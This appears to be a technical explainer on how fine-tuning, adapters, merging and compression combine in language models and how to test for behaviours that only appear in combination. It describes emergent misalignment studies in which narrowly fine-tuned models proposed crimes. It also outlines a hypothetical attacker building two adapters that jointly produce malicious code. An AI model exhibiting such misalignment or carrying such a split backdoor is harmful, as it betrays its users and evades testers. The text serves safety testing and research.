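# Emergent behaviours in language models that carry several fine-tuned modifications, and how to search for them

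## What does it mean for a language model to carry several modifications?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model people use rarely comes straight from its first training run. Its developer has trained it further to answer questions, and someone else may have adapted it to a task, merged it with a related model, corrected a fact or shrunk it to fit on a phone. Each of these lasting changes is a modification. A combination is the set of modifications in one model, with their strengths and sometimes their order. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether a combination can behave in ways that none of its modifications produces alone. If it can, a tester who checks the modifications one by one will miss the behaviour.

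### How training changes a model

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Pretraining sets them. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

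where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. A token that had probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on far less data, starting from the pretrained weights. Its most familiar form uses pairs of questions and responses and usually computes the loss only on the response, so the examples directly demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants.

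Developers can also train a model on documents such as articles, manuals or stories, computing the loss on every token as in pretraining. They do this to teach the model about a field or a set of facts. The documents need not include examples of an assistant answering a user, so any effect on the model's answers is indirect.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single score carries much less information than a written answer.

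### Adapters and weight deltas

Subtract the weights before a modification from the weights after it, and the result is the weight delta, $\Delta W$. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry, which makes the delta as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the delta to a product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$, and leaves $W$ frozen. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

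$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

Here is a toy case with $r = 1$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the frozen matrix gives $(2, 2)$ and the adapter adds $(0.4, 0.8)$, so the layer outputs $(2.4, 2.8)$. Because the adapter has rank one, it can change the output only along the direction $(1, 2)$, by an amount that depends on the input. The adapter's strength is a number that multiplies what it adds, so a strength of 0.5 would halve the addition to $(0.2, 0.4)$.

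LoRA doesn't reduce the number of values needed for a two-by-two matrix, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers where a full delta would have 16.8 million. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that the median rank among 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models was 16. One of an adapter's two factors normally starts at zero, as *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes, so a new adapter doesn't change the model until training changes that factor.

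Whoever runs the model can add $BA$ to $W$ once and save the sum, or keep the adapter separate and add $BAx$ to $Wx$ for each token. Apart from rounding, the outputs are the same. A merged adapter adds no work per token but needs its own full copy of $W$, while separate adapters can share one copy. Separate storage also allows adapters to be combined as late as when a request arrives. Kliukovkin notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, lets users choose an adapter and its scale for each request, and that a research system called DyMerge-LoRA fuses several adapters while it serves the request. Such a combination may be used for only one request and never saved as a file.

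### In sequence, by addition, or in one training run

The simplest way to give a model two modifications is to apply one after the other. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, write this as $\phi_1(\phi_0(f))$, which means applying $\phi_0$ to the model $f$ and then $\phi_1$ to the result. The second round of training starts from weights that the first has already changed, so its weight delta depends on the first, and swapping the two will generally give a different model.

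A model can go through a long sequence of modifications. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), the researchers load a 7-billion-parameter coding model in 4-bit form and train an adapter on it. They then expand the weights to 16 bits, add the adapter's delta and save the result, which they compress again for the next round. Each cycle introduces a relative rounding error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent, a small change to the weights that no one chose for its effect on behaviour.

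Merging works differently. Two people fine-tune the same starting model separately, and a third adds up the deltas:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \lambda_1 \Delta W_1 + \lambda_2 \Delta W_2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strengths. (More elaborate merging rules trim or reweight the deltas first.) Suppose that a second adapter in the toy case adds $(-0.4, 0)$ for the same input. With both strengths at 1 the output becomes $(2.0, 2.8)$, and the first adapter's push on the first coordinate has vanished. Within this one layer, for a fixed input, the contributions simply add. A real model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so adding the weights does not in general add the behaviours.

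Order does not affect a sum, but it does affect repeated averaging. If we average models one and two and then average the result with model three, the third model has half the total weight and the others have a quarter each.

The shared starting model matters when fine-tuned models are merged by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to stay in the same region of low loss, and their internal units keep corresponding roles. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their units arranged differently, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated units.

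The remaining option is to shuffle both sets of examples together and train the model once. Neither dataset comes before the other, and training produces a single delta, which cannot simply be split into a part for each dataset.

For testing, the practical difference between these methods is which single-modification models already exist. Merging starts from two models with one modification each, so the tester can use those. Sequential training produces a model with only the first modification, which is available if someone kept the checkpoint, but the tester has to apply the second modification separately to the starting model. A mixed training run produces neither model, so the tester has to train both.

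### Edits, unlearning and compression

Four other kinds of modification often follow fine-tuning. Knowledge editing changes the model's answers to specific factual questions, such as when a fact is out of date. Machine unlearning is meant to remove unwanted knowledge, such as hazardous biology, without damaging the rest. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.

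These names refer to purposes as much as techniques. For example, Kolbeinsson and colleagues edit facts with a specialised method called MEMIT, with plain fine-tuning, and with LoRA. They describe compression, meaning quantization and pruning, as nearly universal in deployed language models.

These methods change a model's current weights, which include the effects of any earlier modification, so order can matter here too. For example, if a weight is 1.4 and the fine-tuning delta is 0.2, rounding to a whole number before adding the delta gives 1.2, while rounding afterwards gives 2.

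### Chains of changes on public hubs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC was among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Its name shows how it was made. Meta pretrained a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The weights were then reduced to 4 bits, with 16-bit numbers used for the calculations, and the model was packaged for MLC, software that runs models on phones and in browsers.

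The number of modifications a model carries depends on which model you start counting from. A quantized, instruction-tuned model is at least two modifications away from the pretrained model, and instruction tuning usually involves several rounds of training. Someone studying the effect of quantization would start from the instruction-tuned model and count one. Any claim about a combination of modifications therefore needs a stated starting model.

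Longpre and colleagues had annotators record the origins of 2,875 of the most popular models of every type, including image and speech models. These models made up about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Models derived by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 percent of those downloads, and models with two or more successive derivations accounted for 7 percent. The second figure comes closest to measuring how often people download a model with several documented modifications. In the same annotations, models that used quantization accounted for 12.2 percent of downloads in 2025, models that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA) for 8.8 percent, and merged models for 1.3 percent.

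Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) looked beyond popular models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructing family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Some other lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than other derivations, although *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that merged language models often become more popular than their parents.

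The numbers have grown since. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models, with over 113,000 derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), so the count depends heavily on what one calls a derivative. Kliukovkin listed 8,530 adapter repositories for seven base models on 24 November 2026, and cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories in total.

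Not all of these are working modifications. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random and checked them against the base models it had specified, and six passed. Most of the failures had been made for a different base, where they may work well, but others had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. Missing records also make many chains look shorter than they are. In early 2025, fewer than 30 percent of models on the site named their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. None of these counts include private adapters or the internal versions of commercial models.

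### Emergent misalignment: one modification, broad effects

Even a single modification can affect a model's behaviour far outside its target. In the standard example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. All the data concerned code, yet the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

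Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They gave each model 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same domains did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the misalignment.

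The team also found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Pushing the original model along that direction made it misaligned without any fine-tuning, and pushing a misaligned model the opposite way suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The narrow training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining.

Emergent misalignment needs only one modification, so testing that modification alone can find it. The word "emergent" refers to the jump from narrow data to broad behaviour, not to combining modifications. Other training can still change how much misalignment appears. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in one training run, the outcome depended on the share of incorrect answers. When they trained on insecure code and then on harmless examples, their tests no longer detected misalignment after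 200 harmless examples.

The model's earlier training also mattered in some cases. The team used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from two versions of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and the version without earlier safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. In the matching experiments, which fine-tuned GPT-4o on written answers, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

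## When does a combined behaviour count as emergent, and when is it a sum of small effects?

Suppose someone puts two adapters into one model, and the model starts writing phishing emails that it almost always refused to write with either adapter alone. The adapters may do something together that neither does separately, or each may weaken refusal a little, with the two small effects adding up to enough. Telling these apart requires measuring four models (the base model, the model with each adapter alone, and the model with both) and deciding how separate effects should add up.

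### Two meanings of "emergent"

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) calls a capability emergent if it arises from fine-tuning but was never a training target. Emergent misalignment fits this definition. A researcher can apply the definition just by comparing a model's behaviour with its training data.

In the other sense, a behaviour is emergent if the separate effects of the parts, which here are the modifications, don't predict it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces this sense to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that nobody can understand a large aggregate of particles by extrapolating from a few of them.

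A behaviour can be emergent because nobody trained for it or because tests of the separate parts would not predict it, and either can be true without the other. If a model is misaligned although nobody trained it to be, and merging in a harmless cooking adapter leaves it exactly as misaligned, then the behaviour is fully predictable from the model before the merge. Conversely, an attacker could build two adapters that produce malicious code only when both are present. The attacker intended that behaviour, but no test of either adapter alone would predict it.

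One of Zhou and Rodolà's experiments involves both meanings. They studied activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. They tested whether the oracles could name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained on. One oracle had learned to classify internal activity and another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and neither exceeded 9.5 percent accuracy. An oracle trained on both datasets together reached 23.7 percent, which Zhou and Rodolà call "superadditive", though whether that label is right depends on which quantities are added.

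### Four models and one contrast

Let $s$ be any score for a behaviour, such as its expression rate. Two modifications, A and B, give four models to test:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | $s_0$ | $s_B$ |
| **With A** | $s_A$ | $s_{AB}$ |

The interaction contrast is

$$I = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0.$$

The contrast can be rearranged as $(s_{AB} - s_B) - (s_A - s_0)$, which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. It also equals the combined score minus the additive prediction, $s_A + s_B - s_0$. For the oracles, the unmodified model scores 0 on the secret words, so the additive prediction is at most 19.0 percent and the contrast is at least 4.7 percentage points.

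Kolbeinsson and colleagues mainly compare a model's score before and after it receives a second modification. This is the right way to test whether a factual edit survives quantization. But if an edited model loses general knowledge when someone quantizes it, the unedited model might have lost just as much. Checking this requires the other two scores in the table, which are the unedited model's scores before and after quantization.

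Here are four invented cases, scored by how often the model complies with harmful requests:

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2% | 10% | 6% | 14% | 0 |
| Synergy | 2% | 10% | 6% | 40% | +26 |
| Suppression | 2% | 40% | 2% | 5% | −35 |
| Reversal | 20% | 10% | 20% | 45% | +35 |

In synergy, modifications A and B push the score the same way, and together they push it further than the additive prediction. In suppression, B cancels most of A's effect. In reversal, B flips the direction of A's effect. For example, A makes the model safer by itself but more dangerous when B is present, so a tester who saw only A's result would recommend A.

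The sign of the contrast depends on which behaviour one scores. Refusals fall whenever compliance rises, so synergy in compliance is a negative contrast in refusal. Suppression of a safeguard and synergy in the harm it prevents can therefore be the same effect.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Expression rates run from 0 to 100 percent, and a ten-point change near 0 is very different from a ten-point change near 50. Statisticians often convert a rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit.

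Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are 4, and each of two modifications lowers them by 2.5. With one modification the log-odds are 1.5, and with both they are −1. Nothing happens in this model except that two pushes add. The rates of harmful compliance look quite different:

| Scale | Neither | Either alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of compliance | 1.8% | 18.2% | 73.1% | about +38 points |
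| Log-odds of compliance | −4 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −4.02 | −1.70 | −0.31 | −0.93 |

The same four models show strong synergy in probability, no interaction in log-odds, and suppression on the logarithmic scale. The suppression appears because effects are expected to multiply on that scale. Each modification alone makes compliance about ten times as likely, so the two together would be expected to make it about a hundred times as likely, or 185 percent, which is higher than any probability can be.

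Log-odds are a natural scale for checking whether effects add in language models. The network's last step computes a number called a logit for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. The log-odds between any two tokens are the difference between their logits, so if two modifications each add a fixed amount to the logit of the token that begins a refusal, their effects add in log-odds. This argument is weaker for behaviours that a judge must read the full answer to recognise, because a whole answer involves many tokens. Probability is also important, because the number of people who receive harmful answers depends on it. A company deciding whether to release the model in the table should care about the 73 percent, whatever the contrast in log-odds.

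Some departures from additivity persist on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. If effects are additive, A must move the score in the same direction with B as without it, so a reversal rules out additivity on all such scales. So does a modification that has exactly zero effect alone but a real effect alongside another. Ordinary synergy depends on the scale. If A and B each raise the score and both together raise it further, some order-preserving rescaling always makes the effects additive. For instance, when A and B have equal effects, the four scores can be relabelled 0, 1, 1 and 2. A claim of synergy therefore means little until the tester has named the scale, preferably before seeing the results.

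Averaging over prompts can also create a nonzero contrast. Suppose half the prompts start at log-odds of −8 for a harmful answer, the other half start at −2, and each modification adds 2 on every prompt. The effects are additive for each prompt, but if a tester pools the answers and computes log-odds from the average rates, the contrast is −0.77 instead of 0. Calculating the contrast for each prompt before averaging avoids this.

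### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued at length over a similar question about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the idea that some abilities are missing from smaller models and appear unpredictably in larger ones. Berti and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

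Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right. If the tokens are independent (an approximation, as they acknowledge), accuracy is about

$$p^L.$$

A steady rise in $p$ then produces a late, steep rise in accuracy. The same formula applies to modifications. If $p$ is 0.60 for the unmodified model, 0.75 with either modification alone and 0.90 with both, the contrast in $p$ is zero. But accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 7.8 percent to 23.7 percent with one modification and 59.0 percent with both, a contrast of 19 points.

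A cutoff has a still stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a binary ability as the probability $\mathbb{P}\{Z > \tau\}$ that an underlying score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a judge rates a model's answers for safety from 0 to 100, and a tester calls the model unsafe if its average is below 40. The unmodified model averages 80, and each modification lowers the average by 25 points. The model therefore averages 55 with either modification alone and 30 with both, so the tester calls it unsafe only when it has both. This looks like a clear case of emergence, but the underlying contrast is zero because the two effects on the average add.

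Schaeffer and colleagues examined hand-labelled cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92 percent of them appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. When the researchers rescored one model family's multiple-choice results with a continuous measure, the jumps in score disappeared.

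Some jumps remain even when the metric gives partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already found this when it rescored three BIG-Bench tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two multiple-choice exams, the probability of the correct answer also rose abruptly once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Berti and colleagues also object to one of the continuous metrics, token edit distance. It counts wrong tokens, so answering 2724 instead of 9724 is an error of one token, although the sum is off by 7,000.

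*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on variation between training runs. The researchers trained many copies of the same small model, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which an ability seems to emerge, the copies split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded, and the split remained when they were scored with a continuous error measure. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance of landing in the successful group rises smoothly with size, but a curve drawn from one run per size can jump. A tester usually has only one trained copy of each adapter, so a combined behaviour might appear with that copy but not with another trained on the same data.

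The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that, as of November 2026, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. Researchers have not settled which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues consider an ability most convincingly emergent if researchers can find a compact internal mechanism that explains it and show that changing the mechanism changes the ability. This standard is demanding for combined modifications, but unlike a contrast, it doesn't depend on how anyone scores the answers.

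### Zero out of 100 is not zero

Sampling responses under each modification alone and finding no example of a behaviour does not prove that the behaviour is absent. If the true rate is 3 percent, a sample of 100 responses will contain no example about one time in twenty, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. Zero out of 100 is therefore consistent with a rate of nearly 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

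A rate that low can matter a great deal in combination. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, where the odds are $o = p/(1-p)$, so the additive prediction is

$$o_{AB} = \frac{o_A \, o_B}{o_0}.$$

If a behaviour appears in 3 percent of responses under each modification alone and in 0.1 percent under neither, two modifications that do not interact on the log-odds scale have predicted combined odds of $0.0309^2 / 0.0010 \approx 0.96$, a rate of about 49 percent. A tester could therefore miss the behaviour when testing each modification alone, then see it in about half of all responses when testing both together.

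That result would take bad luck, because at rates of 3 percent, both samples of 100 would show no instances of the behaviour only about once in 440 tries. At 1 percent, this happens 13 percent of the time, and the prediction for the combination is 9 percent. The prediction is most sensitive to the rarest rate, the baseline, which is also the hardest to measure. If the baseline is 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the two rates of 3 percent predict 91 percent for the combination. Similarly, if the unmodified model's true accuracy were 1 percent, additive log-odds could predict up to 52 percent for the oracle trained on both datasets, far above the 23.7 percent it reached. The oracle result is therefore superadditive in accuracy, but this is unproven for log-odds.

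Low rates of this kind are common in safety-trained models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five such models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These figures are shares of requests, not expression rates. The rate for any one request may still be tiny, and the formula above multiplies such tiny rates.

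Taking 10,000 samples for every cell is expensive. Angell and colleagues describe a cheaper way, called importance sampling. They push the model's internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, sample $k$ answers from this altered model, and then correct for having altered it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. A tester with access to the model's weights and a suitable direction for the behaviour could use the method on each cell of the table.

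Sampling is unnecessary if the behaviour depends on one token, such as "yes" or "no", because the model outputs that token's probability directly. A single calculation can then reveal a change from 0.0001 to 0.002, whereas 100 samples would probably not show the behaviour at either probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that if the phrase that indicates the behaviour can occur anywhere in a response, researchers cannot compute its probability this easily and must sample repeatedly.

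Graded scores help with the remaining behaviours. If a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100, the ratings may show that A lowers the average from 90 to 75 even though no answer crosses the line for "harmful". The judge's scale is also arbitrary, so it helps to repeat the analysis with several cutoffs. Zhou and Rodolà tried six pairs of cutoffs on the same judge scores when comparing how quickly two kinds of misalignment faded in merged models, and the direction of the difference never reversed.

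### Why weight changes interact

The contrast also has a mathematical form that shows where interactions come from. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights, $a$ and $b$ the two weight deltas, and $s(\theta)$ a score that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-odds of refusal on one prompt. For a small change $a$,

$$s(\theta + a) \approx s(\theta) + \nabla s^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top H a.$$

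The gradient $\nabla s$ gives the effect of each weight by itself. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries give how much the effect of changing one weight depends on another. Writing the same approximation for $b$ and for $a+b$ and substituting all three into the contrast cancels almost everything. What remains is

$$I \approx a^\top H b.$$

The separate effects cancel, including each delta's own curvature. This leaves only the cross-term, which neither single-factor test contains. If the strengths are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the cross-term becomes $\lambda_1 \lambda_2\, a^\top H b$, so halving both strengths quarters the interaction but only halves the first-order effects.

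The simplest case is a product of two layers. Let the output be $y = w_2 w_1 x$, with both weights starting at zero. Modification A alone sets $w_1$ to 2, so the first layer writes a feature, but the output stays zero because $w_2$ is still zero. Modification B alone sets $w_2$ to 3, so the second layer can read the feature, but the output is again zero because $w_1$ is still zero. With both modifications and $x = 1$, the output is 6. The modifications interact even though they change different weights and their deltas are therefore orthogonal.

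A real layer has many features, and the same thing can happen along one direction among thousands. Suppose $W_1$ feeds into $W_2$. A adds $u p^\top$ to $W_1$, which writes direction $u$ whenever the input contains pattern $p$. B adds $q u^\top$ to $W_2$, which reads direction $u$ and outputs $q$. If the original layers neither write nor read $u$, each change alone has exactly no effect. Together they add

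$$q\,(u^\top u)(p^\top x)$$

to the output. Each change here is a rank-one adapter. No rescaling can remove this interaction, and no number of samples from the single-modification models would reveal it.

The Hessian also explains how a change of scale can create a contrast. If $g$ converts the score to another scale, the cross-term on the new scale is

$$g'(s)\, a^\top H b + g''(s)\,(\nabla s^\top a)(\nabla s^\top b).$$

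The first part is the model's own interaction, multiplied by the slope of the new scale. The second part is the product of the two separate effects, multiplied by the curvature of the scale. If either modification has no first-order effect on the score, the second part is zero. For small changes, then, a change of scale can create an interaction only between modifications that each have an effect alone, so it's worth measuring small effects precisely instead of recording them as absent.

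*AdaRank* (2025), which develops a method for merging models, measured this contrast directly, using loss as the score. A weight delta is a sum of rank-one pieces of different sizes, and *AdaRank* added the largest piece from one task's delta with each piece from another's. The interactions were biggest when both pieces were large. When the sizes were equalised, the choice of piece made little difference to the interaction. Larger pieces amplify any interaction between them, but size alone can't identify a dangerous pair.

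Nobody needs to compute the Hessian of a model with billions of weights to estimate its cross-term. *MAP* (2024), another merging method, fits each task's score as a quadratic function of the merge strengths:

$$s(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) \approx e + b_1\lambda_1 + b_2\lambda_2 + A_{11}\lambda_1^2 + 2A_{12}\lambda_1\lambda_2 + A_{22}\lambda_2^2.$$

With two tasks, the quadratic has six coefficients, and about 20 merged models at different strengths are enough to fit them. The interaction contrast at full strength is $2A_{12}$. *MAP* uses the quadratic to find good trade-offs between tasks, but a tester could fit it to the log-odds of an unwanted behaviour instead. It will miss a behaviour that switches on suddenly between two strengths.

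### When modifications do not interact

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a condition under which weight deltas combine without interfering. They call it weight disentanglement. Each task $t$ has a delta $\tau_t$, a strength $\alpha_t$ and its own set of inputs $\mathcal{D}_t$, and the sets do not overlap. The model $f$ is disentangled if

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t,\\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

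A model with a medical and a legal adapter would answer a medical question exactly as if it had only the medical adapter. It would answer a gardening question like the original model.

Disentanglement is stricter than a contrast of zero. Two adapters that each make every answer slightly shorter violate it even if their effects add perfectly, because both act on the same inputs. If a medical and a legal adapter are disentangled, a model with both answers a medical question as it would with only the medical adapter, and a model with only the legal adapter answers as it would with neither. The contrast is therefore zero on every scale, whereas plain additivity on one scale doesn't guarantee additivity on another.

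Real models partly satisfy the condition. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by counting how often adding a second delta changed its classifications. Changes were rare when both strengths were small and became more common when the strengths went above 1. The test counts only changed labels, so it would miss any shift too small to change one. When they merged the deltas for eight tasks, the smallest model kept an average of 76.5 percent of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the largest kept 88.8 percent. Merging failed almost completely with randomly initialised models, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the disentanglement.

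Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, looked for the cause of weight disentanglement. They prove that tasks are disentangled if they rely on separate internal features, assuming that the model's output responds linearly to changes in its weights. They also say that features in real models are rarely so separate. When two tasks share a feature, the delta for one changes the outputs for the other.

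That kind of interference is easier to find than an interaction. Under the linear assumption of Liu and colleagues, the legal adapter disturbs medical answers by the same amount whether or not the medical adapter is present, so a tester can detect the interference by loading only the legal adapter and asking medical questions. The cross-term $a^\top H b$ is zero in a linear model, and in a real model it appears only when both deltas are present.

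Disentanglement also requires that each modification have a domain and affect behaviour only within it. Emergent misalignment violates this condition with a single fine-tune, and so would any behavioural coupling, in which training for one behaviour brings out another. Good scores for two adapters on their intended tasks are therefore weak evidence about what they do together on everything else.

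### A working definition

For a stated starting model and set of prompts, a behaviour counts as an emergent combined behaviour of two modifications if:

1. its expression rate with both modifications is above a stated threshold;
2. its rate with neither, and with each one alone, is below a lower stated threshold, even at the top of the range that sampling error allows;
3. its rate with both exceeds the additive prediction, on a stated scale, by more than sampling error can explain.

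With three or more modifications, the second condition applies to every smaller combination, since otherwise a pair alone might produce the behaviour. The third condition should normally use log-odds, with the contrast in probability reported beside it. The refusal example fails the second and third conditions, because 18.2 percent is not rare and the log-odds add exactly. The behaviour would still be a reason not to release the model. The two-layer example meets the conditions if the behaviour is frequent enough with both changes in place.

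Under this definition two careful testers can reach different verdicts on the same pair of adapters, so each has to declare five choices.

The baseline comes first because it can determine how large an effect looks. If the refusal example starts at log-odds of 8 instead of 4 and the modifications stay the same, harmful compliance is 0.03 percent with neither modification, 0.4 percent with either alone and 4.7 percent with both, and the contrast in probability shrinks from 38 points to 4. The tester also needs to declare the scale, for the reasons above, and whether they computed the contrast prompt by prompt. The thresholds include the cutoff a judge uses for one answer and the rates that count as "rare" and "present". "At most 1 percent alone and at least 20 percent together" is a usable rule, though showing that a rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 responses with no examples of the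 behaviour, and estimating a contrast reliably can take many more.

The strength of the modifications matters because testing them at half strength may reveal only a quarter of their interaction. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compute their measures at several levels of compression for a similar reason.

If modifications A and B are applied one after the other, the "both" cell has two scores, one for A before B and one for B before A. Kolbeinsson and colleagues define order sensitivity at a given setting as the absolute difference between these scores. The other three cells don't depend on order, so this is also the absolute difference between the two interaction contrasts. A pair of modifications can therefore count as emergent in only one of the two orders.

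## Why does testing one modification at a time miss these behaviours?

Testing the starting model and then each of two modifications alone fills three of the four cells in the table of scores. The interaction contrast also needs the fourth. Here are two invented pairs of adapters, scored by how often the model urges users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. In the first pair the effects add:

| First pair | Without B | With B |
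|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1% | 2% |
| **With A** | 3% | 6% |

In the second pair they do not:

| Second pair | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1% | 2% |
| **With A** | 3% | 64% |

A tester who never loads both adapters gets 1, 3 and 2 percent either way, and has no reason to treat the pairs differently. To see why more data on these three models would not help, write the log-odds of the behaviour as

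$$\ell = \mu + \alpha x_A + \beta x_B + \gamma\, x_A x_B,$$

where $x_A$ is 1 if the model carries A and 0 if it does not, and likewise for $x_B$. The starting model gives $\mu$, the model with A gives $\mu + \alpha$, and the model with B gives $\mu + \beta$. In all three, the product $x_A x_B$ is zero, so $\gamma$, which is the interaction contrast, drops out. It is about 0 for the first pair and 3.3 for the second, and any other value would fit the three measurements equally well. A million more responses from these models would pin down $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and leave $\gamma$ completely open.

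The tester can predict the fourth cell only by assuming something about $\gamma$. A tester who approves a combination because each part passed its tests is assuming that $\gamma$ is close to zero or in the safe direction.

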